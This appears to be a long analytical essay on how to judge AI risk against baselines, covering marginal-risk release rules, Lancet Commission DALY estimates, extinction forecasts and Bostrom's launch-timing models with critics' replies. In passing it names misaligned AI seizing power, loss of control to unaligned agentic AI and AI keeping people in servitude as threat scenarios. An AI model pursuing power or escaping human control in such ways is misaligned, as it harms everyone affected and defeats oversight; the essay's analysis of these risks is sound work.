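The main objection to judging AI releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2%, and ten successive releases each add 1 percentage point. A rule that blocks any release adding more than 2 points would allow all ten. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor, even though the total risk had risen from 2% to 12%.

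OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows the progressive weakening of safeguards but doesn't stop it. If safeguards were scored out of 100, a company at 90 with a careless competitor at 60 could drop to 61 and still be the more protective of the two. Much then depends on how strictly the company applies the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise. If "overall risk" already includes the competitor's system, the risk added by a further drop may look negligible.

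Defenders of these clauses reply that one developer's restraint changes little if others proceed. In the example, if only the seventh developer holds back, the risk ends at 11% instead of 12%. If the eighth system can do everything the seventh could, the risk still ends at 12%. Anthropic adds in its 2026 policy that a developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

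The reply is sound advice for the seventh developer, at least if its rivals really will go ahead. But all ten developers can give the same reply, including the one whose release the other nine cite to justify their own. A government that can set rules for all ten is choosing between 2% and 12%.

One remedy is to measure from a fixed date. If the increase were measured from before the first of the ten releases, the third release would bring it to 3 points and break the 2-point rule. OpenAI's framework already uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. It classes a model's biological capability as "High" if, among other things, the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But the framework's clause on rivals lets a moving baseline affect how much protection the model needs.

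A fixed date also has drawbacks. Using one attributes 10 points to the tenth developer, which added only 1. That assigns blame unfairly and is a poor guide to what the developer could prevent alone. The comparison also becomes harder to measure each year, because volunteers who are used to AI assistance have to work as if it were still 2021. Developers could avoid much of this trouble by reporting both the latest increase and the total since the fixed date, as in the earlier case of a government's yearly review.

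### From single systems to advanced AI

Task-by-task comparisons like Waymo's can't simply be added up to judge advanced AI, because the available ones are a biased sample. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other operators do not, so outsiders can't calculate the others' crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). One of those operators was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. A human driver would probably have stopped, but the robotaxi drove on and dragged her 20 feet, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

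An AI system can also do less harm per use than what it replaces but more harm in total, if it is used much more. Robotaxis with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would still increase the total number of these crashes if they drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Robotaxi trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not made at all, replace no driving, so they add crashes. Similarly, AI could produce lower emissions than a person each time it does a task, but higher emissions overall if cheap AI leads people to have the task done far more often.

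Past performance records also provide little information about rare disasters. Suppose a driverless fleet prevents 100 deaths a year but has a 1% yearly chance of a faulty software update that kills 20,000 people. The faulty update would cause an average of 200 deaths a year, 100 more than the fleet prevents, yet more likely than not the fleet would run for 60 years without one. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, cars that share software can all make the same mistake on the same day.

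The main weakness of a replacement baseline is that it holds the rest of the world fixed. That is reasonable when one taxi company adopts AI, but not for a technology that could take over most cognitive work. AI systems might each do a job better than the person they replaced, yet together leave most people without wages or political influence. Some of the most serious possibilities, such as misaligned AI seizing power, have no existing job to serve as a comparison. To judge these effects, an analyst has to return to the no-AI path or the delay path, which requires all the forecasting that the replacement baseline avoided.

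## How much harm people already suffer, and how AI risk compares

Any forecast of the no-AI path has to include the illness and early death that people would suffer anyway. Health researchers have measured this harm for decades and have projected it to 2100. In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* also estimated the threat from AI in the same unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), so the two can be compared directly, although the AI figure is far less certain.

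### How a DALY is calculated

One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. For any disease or injury,

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

Researchers calculate the years of life lost by counting, for each death, the years the person could still have expected to live. They calculate the years lived with disability by multiplying the time people spend with a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The weights come from surveys in which respondents judge which of two described people is healthier. Suppose a woman lives for ten years with a heart condition weighted 0.2 and dies of it at 60, when she could have expected another 30 years. Her illness adds 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

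The 30 years come from a reference table based on the lowest death rates in any sizeable population. Researchers apply the table to everyone, so a death at 60 counts the same in Chad as in Japan. This baseline gives a 90-year-old only a few more years, so deaths in very old age add little to the total. Someone who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing would say the table leaves out most of the loss.

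The world lost 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025). That is about a third of a year of healthy life for each person alive. Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, accounted for 1.80 billion DALYs, including 193 million from heart disease and 157 million from stroke.

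### The Lancet Commission's forecast

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health looked for the threats that could cause the greatest loss of healthy life between 2025 and 2100, and chose 17, from smoking to nuclear war. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

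The Commission's baseline forecast is 246 billion DALYs over the period, as Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. That is about 3.3 billion a year, more than in 2023, largely because the population will grow and age. The loss per person will hardly change. People will live longer but spend more of those years in poor health.

The World Health Summit's *Future Health Scenario Platform* describes this kind of reference scenario in IHME's forecasts as the most likely future if recent trends continue. Advanced AI has had little effect on those trends so far, so the 246 billion is a reasonable proxy for what would happen without it.

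The Commission ranks threats by a different quantity, the "amenable" burden. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that this is the difference in expected DALYs between the best and worst plausible futures the Commission modelled for each threat. The table gives six of the 17 threats, with the figures for malicious AI and nuclear conflict taken from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

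| Threat | Amenable burden, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
| --- | --- |
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict, including famine | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

The Commission equates a billion DALYs with two COVID-19 pandemics, so the AI figure is equivalent to about 21 such pandemics. The climate figure compares warming of 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and leaves out harms that are harder to measure, such as displacement and drought.

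These numbers measure the gap between the best and worst plausible futures, so they shouldn't be read as shares of the 246 billion. Suppose a threat would cause 20 billion DALYs on current trends, 12 billion in the best plausible future and 30 billion in the worst. Its amenable burden is 18 billion, but policy could avert at most 8 billion relative to current trends. The other 10 billion is extra harm in the worst future, which may never happen. The measure helps a health minister see where decisions matter most, but it is much less useful for judging how far the world could improve on the no-AI path.

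The totals for each threat can't be added together either, because the Commission calculated them separately and they overlap. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack 25 years early, and treating either his obesity or his high blood pressure would have prevented it. Both threats' totals include his 25 years, so adding them would count 50. Extinction creates more overlap, because if a nuclear war killed everyone in 2050, nobody would be left to suffer from obesity in 2060.

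### Where the AI figure comes from

Researchers can estimate deaths from smoking using records of smokers who died, but no such record exists for human extinction, so the Commission relied on forecasts. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces them to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 89 superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists at 3%.

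The Commission describes a broader danger than the label "malicious AI" suggests. It discusses people using AI to design biological weapons or bring down financial systems, but it also lists "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" (quoted in Cribb, 2026, *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*). The figure may therefore cover some of the risk from misaligned AI as well as the risk from misuse.

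A rough calculation shows how strongly the comparison depends on the chance of extinction. Suppose extinction would take an average of 50 years of healthy life from each of 9 billion people, a loss of 450 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by the chance of extinction gives the expected loss. The last column shows how much of the 246 billion DALYs in the reference forecast AI would have to prevent to offset the expected loss.

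| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected loss (billion DALYs) | Cut in ordinary illness and early death that would offset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 3% | 13.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 45 | 18% |

At the superforecasters' odds, extinction from AI would rank with climate change in the Commission's table, and at the specialists' odds it would rank with income inequality. At odds of 10%, its expected harm would be nearly twice that of obesity. The Commission's figure of 10.4 billion falls between the first two rows, but it is the difference between two scenarios, so it need not match either row.

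The same uncertainty undermines the comparison with nuclear war. The reported AI burden is only 11% higher than the nuclear one, while the two groups of forecasters disagreed about AI by a factor of more than seven, so combining their answers slightly differently could make the nuclear burden the larger one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 nonetheless ran a headline saying that AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity.

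### Newer forecasts

The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its participants had seen none of the progress since then. The table adds more recent forecasts from several prominent people in the industry to the tournament's. Jensen Huang's comes from 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) and the others from Anderson.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
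| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Elon Musk | "Annihilation" | Not stated | 20% |
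| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, 2026 | AI destroys the world | By 2030 | 0% |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Huang could be right about 2030 and the specialists right about 2100. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people would survive. The gap between Hubinger and the tournament, on the other hand, is even wider than the percentages suggest, because Hubinger's period is so much shorter. Spread evenly over the years, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and 3% between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.04% a year. Hubinger's yearly risk is thus roughly 27 times that of the AI specialists and 200 times that of the superforecasters. (None of them claimed that the risk is spread evenly.)

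The newer odds are not a good replacement for the 2022 ones because they don't come from a comparable group. The tournament asked all its participants the same question. Journalists quote Hubinger and Huang because they hold important jobs and have striking views, and nobody knows how typical those views are. The older forecasts are out of date and the newer ones are a few individual opinions, so a careful comparison should try the whole range from 0.4% to 10%.

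Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects such numbers as unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them, according to 凤凰网. She is right that a single extinction forecast can't be checked in time to be useful. Forecasters can be judged on questions that resolve sooner, but a good record on elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Still, a government that leaves AI risk out of its calculations because the odds are unknown is in effect assuming they are zero, and it has no better evidence for zero than for 3%.

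Murray calls malicious AI a "wildcard", according to *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Commission left out another possible cause of extinction, "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones), because it was too early to quantify. A sceptic could fairly ask why the Commission didn't leave out AI for the same reason.

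### Harm people cause and harm they fail to prevent

About 60 million people die each year. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) found that heart disease and stroke killed the most people in 2023, while COVID-19 had fallen to 20th place. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) reports that non-communicable diseases kill more than 43 million people a year, 18 million of them under 70. The other 25 million or so are 70 or older, and most die of diseases that become far more common with age.

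People cause some of these deaths and merely fail to prevent others. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year and air pollution about 7 million, mostly through heart and lung disease. The Commission's model predicts 81 million deaths from conventional war by 2100, an average of about 1.1 million a year. Together these three causes account for about 15 million deaths a year, a quarter of the total, not counting murder and road crashes. Most of the remaining deaths come from ageing, infection and other diseases that nobody inflicted. Tuberculosis, malaria and HIV, for example, together kill about 2.5 million people a year.

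Harm caused by people makes up a smaller share of DALYs than of deaths, because tobacco and dirty air kill mostly older people, who have fewer years left to lose. Smoking accounts for more than a tenth of deaths but only 5.8% of DALYs. If harm caused by people makes up 15% of all DALYs, counting only that harm shrinks the reference forecast from 246 billion DALYs to 37 billion. The reported AI burden then rises from 4% of the baseline to 28%, even though the AI and disease forecasts are unchanged.

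Causing harm is often hard to distinguish from failing to prevent it. A family that cooks over a wood fire because it can't afford gas pollutes its own air, and a smoker may have started at 14 because of an advertisement. Foreign aid is an even harder case. One of the 17 threats is the collapse of international funding for health, and the Commission expects sub-Saharan Africa to bear about 70% of the avoidable burden. If a donor stops paying for a clinic's medicines and patients die, the donor has made them worse off compared with last year, but has only stopped helping compared with a world in which it was never involved. Whether these deaths count as harm the donor caused therefore depends on whether the baseline is the status quo or inaction.

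Which total to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The narrow total suits judgements about conduct, such as whether AI systems would treat people worse than people treat each other. Judging AI's net impact requires the full total, since a child who dies of malaria loses as much as a child who dies in an air raid. An analyst has to use the same total for both futures. Counting every heart attack in the future without advanced AI, but only deliberate killings in the future with it, would make AI look good even if it prevented none of the heart attacks.

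Under the with-and-without rule, AI gets credit for preventing only the part of the 246 billion DALYs that people would not have prevented without it. Tackling known risks such as high blood sugar and excess weight could prevent nearly half of all death and disability, according to a *Lancet* press release on Scimex, a science news service. If governments tackled these risks in the next 20 years without advanced AI, people would be far healthier than in the reference forecast, and AI would have less left to cure. If they would otherwise keep failing to do so, AI gets credit only if it changes what they do or makes the remedy much cheaper.

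### What the totals leave out

The Commission estimated the harm malicious AI could do but did not subtract anything for diseases that AI might help cure, so its 10.4 billion is not a net impact. If that were all the harm expected from AI, a 4.2% cut in the reference burden would offset it, as would closing a little under half of the gap between the best and worst futures for obesity. Either would be a modest achievement for a technology that may transform medicine. But if the chance of extinction is 10%, the required cut is 18%, and the 4.2% and 18% figures both exclude everyone who would have been born after the catastrophe.

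That omission is built into the unit, because DALYs record losses only to people who exist. The Commission expects better education to reduce the disease burden partly by slowing population growth. Fewer births mean less illness, but the total doesn't include the healthy years those people would have had. The illness avoided would even count as a partial benefit of extinction. If everyone died in 2050, the world would lose several hundred billion DALYs at once but avoid all the illness of the following 50 years, which is about 160 billion DALYs in the reference forecast. This may be tolerable on a person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view it leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. The totals also exclude animals.

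The Commission's estimates are also averages over very different outcomes. Its estimate for nuclear conflict includes 133 million avoidable deaths, about 1.5% of a population of 9 billion, but the outcomes it considered range from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors worldwide. The AI figure likewise combines a large chance of no catastrophe with a small chance of losing everyone. A world that suffered 21 pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 by 2100 would lose the same 10.4 billion DALYs, but it could recover after each one. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should give AI risk more weight than its place in the Commission's table implies.

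## The choice for people alive today: launch, delay or never

About 170,000 people die every day, and without advanced AI nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes these deaths in the baseline and asks when, if ever, people alive today should want advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

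Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a heart patient. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but it could also bring many healthy years. Postponing the surgery may be worthwhile if a better surgeon will soon be available, though the patient could die while waiting.

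The analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today has a fatal condition, but humanity continues because new people replace those who die. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which gives no weight to that replacement, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

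### The go/no-go rule

The simplest version of the choice is between launching advanced AI now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without it, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that everyone dies immediately if the launch fails, and that if it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

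Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without AI and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if

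x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

| Years left without AI | Years left after a successful launch | Value of a year after launch, relative to now | Launching is better if the risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1,400 | 1 | 97% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 2 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1 | 93% |
| 40 | 60 | 1 | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 120 | 1 | 17% |

The rows with 100 years apply the same rule to a world in which medicine advances a long way without AI. The threshold depends far more on how many years AI adds than on how many years people would have without it. If AI cured many diseases but did not slow ageing, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of 33% at most. The 97% figure is therefore irrelevant to someone who doubts that AI could do more.

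An average also doesn't show how far apart the possible outcomes are. If launching carries a 97% risk of killing everyone, it gives people an expected 42 more years of life, slightly more than the 40 they have now. That figure averages a 97% chance that everyone dies at once and a 3% chance that everyone lives for many centuries.

### How long to wait

The go/no-go rule leaves out the delay path. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety research shrinks it by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live

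E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years. The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would gain. The rate r measures safety progress, and it is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year.

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best moment to launch, which is when the remaining risk has fallen to

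(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6%. Another year of work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year and miss a successful launch they would otherwise have lived to enjoy, so the gain and loss cancel out. If the risk starts below 18.6%, launching at once is the best choice under the model.

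The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
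| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety barely improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves quickly. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If the initial risk is 99% and safety does not improve, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

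These delays are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people will die in the near future. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. That is about 0.75% of the population, a lower rate because most people are not yet old. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, far fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes.

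### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which Bostrom represents with a yearly discount of 3%. This shrinks the prize from 1,400 years to about 33, and the stake from 40 years to about 18. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, down from 97% without discounting.

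Two further adjustments partly offset each other. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which favours launching sooner. But people may value each extra year less if they already expect to have many. Bostrom models this by raising total discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, in line with estimates from health economics. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays are from the paper and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The thresholds follow from the paper's formulas.

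| Assumption added | Launching now beats never if the risk is below | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The delays change by a few years at most, so Bostrom considers the results fairly robust. The threshold for launching at all is much less stable.

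With a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, it is worth waiting whenever the risk exceeds about 34%, however much launch would improve the quality of life, because a better future also makes it more important to survive to reach it. A higher discount rate lengthens the best delay if life after launch is no better than now, but can shorten it if life is twice as good, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. In that case, with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay falls from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at 5%.

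The allowance for caution is small. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. A person with the preferences in the last row would also refuse, but would accept if the prize were a life worth a little over two and a half times their remaining one, a bet many people would surely still refuse. The estimates behind the 0.74 come from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for gambles on many centuries of life.

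### Move quickly, then pause

Safety research might speed up once developers have the finished system, because they could test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time until someone can deploy advanced AI and a deliberate pause after that. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years and to 2% after that.

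This burst of progress removes almost half the risk in 1.3 years. If the system is available today, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. The pauses tend to end exactly when a period of faster progress ends. With an initial risk of 50%, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 26%.

The same assumption gives a reason to build advanced AI quickly. Suppose it is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety improves by only 5% a year until the system exists. If people could choose the date freely, their best option in the model would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on rates of progress that are assumed, not measured. It also requires developers who have just raced to build the system to stop once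 they have it, and Bostrom notes that any developer's lead over its rivals is currently a few months.

A fixed launch date is worse than a rule that responds to evidence. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, but they still help. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The benefit disappears if developers launch regardless of the results.

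Bostrom also lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. If governments impose it too early, people may refuse a second one when it would help more. Work may move to military projects or to less careful countries. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively afterwards. A temporary ban may also become permanent. These dangers are real, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer pausing to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

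### Whose delay

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the basic timing model, an immediate launch is best for an 80-year-old with eight years left on average, because any risk below 54% is low enough. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, it is best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk falls to 13%. By then about four in five of the 80-year-olds would have died.

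Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But it is hard to settle who is worse off when people differ in age. An 80-year-old is arguably fortunate to have had so many years. Bostrom objects with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The younger child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less so far.

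The paper describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that adds little. This view would favour a much longer delay, because the old would have little to gain from a launch while the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI would remove. The paper also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

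### What people want besides longer lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent under present circumstances. He objects that it counts only people alive today and considers little about them except how long and how well they live. He writes that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

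Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does consider people's concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these wishes might roughly cancel out. That is plausible for love between people who are already alive, but no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue or the wish to have descendants. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes and said they belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which might never be written.

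People in that discussion disagreed about how strongly people wish for humanity to survive. Some pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Others answered that governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for centuries ahead. But the wish would not have to be very strong to matter. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after eight months, at a risk of 18.6%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's sake, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of 6.4%. Life expectancy falls so slowly as the launch moves past the best date that this small concession would remove about two-thirds of the risk of extinction.

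In the same discussion Bostrom declined to defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view to hold all things considered. He said it could be one part of a more complex ethics, and that philosophers normally work out what each part implies. Häggström had anticipated this defence and thinks it lets the paper promote a reckless policy while disowning it. The complaint has some merit. The abstract of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, states that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The disclaimer that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy comes only in the body of the paper. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly in support of acceleration, Bostrom called this plausible.

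### Consent

Surgeons need a patient's permission to operate, and Häggström points out that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but he considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

Bostrom did not discuss that proposal in the exchange under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he did answer a critic who said the analysis takes the decision away from the patient. He replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that an adviser can still set out the risks. He added that what happens with AI will probably depend on processes that are far from ideal, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may act on the result. A heart patient who accepts a 10% risk of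 death risks only their own life, whereas a developer who accepts the same risk imposes it on billions of people, including many who would refuse it.

### Is a 97% risk "acceptable"?

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One critic used this to construct a trade in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this trade monstrous, but under the go/no-go rule it scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The critic added that the trade is the better of the two for anyone who cares at all about the future of humanity, because it leaves survivors.

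Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, so it would be misleading to conclude from it that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models include some of what the rule omits. There may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The trade also makes people's fates extremely unequal, which some people consider bad in itself.

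The reply refutes the claim that anyone should accept a 97% risk, but in the later models launching is still the best choice at high risks. In the model that includes discounting, better lives and diminishing value, if the initial risk is 50% and progress reduces it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 21%. In the critic's trade, that would mean the death of about one person in five.

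The models also assume that everybody gets the longer life. Suppose the treatments reached only a tenth of humanity and changed nothing for the rest. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the rule would allow any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Critics have suggested that powerful people, or AI itself, could keep others in permanent servitude. Someone who expects a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of success gains an average of 100 years by launching. If 5 of those 90 percentage points were instead a chance of 1,400 years of misery, as bad per year as ordinary life is good, the average gain would fall to 30 years.

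### Medicine without AI

The baseline of 40 remaining years assumes that medicine will not advance much without advanced AI. Bostrom says that an effective treatment for ageing would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AI, since most of them would still be alive.

The paper tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as advanced AI becomes available. If that happens today and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years with a 1.5% rate. If the world instead becomes more dangerous and the death rate doubles, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months.

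Critics objected that the paper gives no probability for such medical progress, although it models safety research in great detail. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. He added that a civilisation that waits might collapse before it builds advanced AI.

The critics' point matters much more for the length of the delay than for the choice between launching and never launching. If people had 100 years left to live without AI, the go/no-go threshold would fall only from 97% to 93%. In the timing model, however, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year would rise from eight months to almost nine years. A rough estimate of future medical progress is therefore enough for comparing AI with the no-AI path, but not for comparing it with the delay path.

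### Growth against extinction

Almost everything people gain in these models is extra time. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studies a similar gamble in which the main gain is money. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how many years to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

A small example shows how such a model works. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI makes people 10% richer in every later year, but also makes it 1% less likely that there will be any later years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Continuing pays as long as

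10% > 1% × v,

so the planner should stop when v reaches 10. It rises over time because richer people get less from an extra dollar and so give up more dollars to stay alive.

The result depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Suppose v starts at 6. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, v reaches 10 after 40 years, and the planner will have accepted a 33% chance of extinction by then. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, and the accepted risk is only 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics. Jones likewise found that the best running time is highly sensitive to this assumption.

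Jones also found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall helps explain why. As people grow richer, extra consumption soon loses most of its value, but extra years of life do not. The two approaches therefore conflict less than a comparison of 4% with 97% suggests. Cautious people should accept very little risk for an AI that would only make them richer, but may accept a great deal for one that would let them live for centuries. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI would extend lives that much or only raise incomes.

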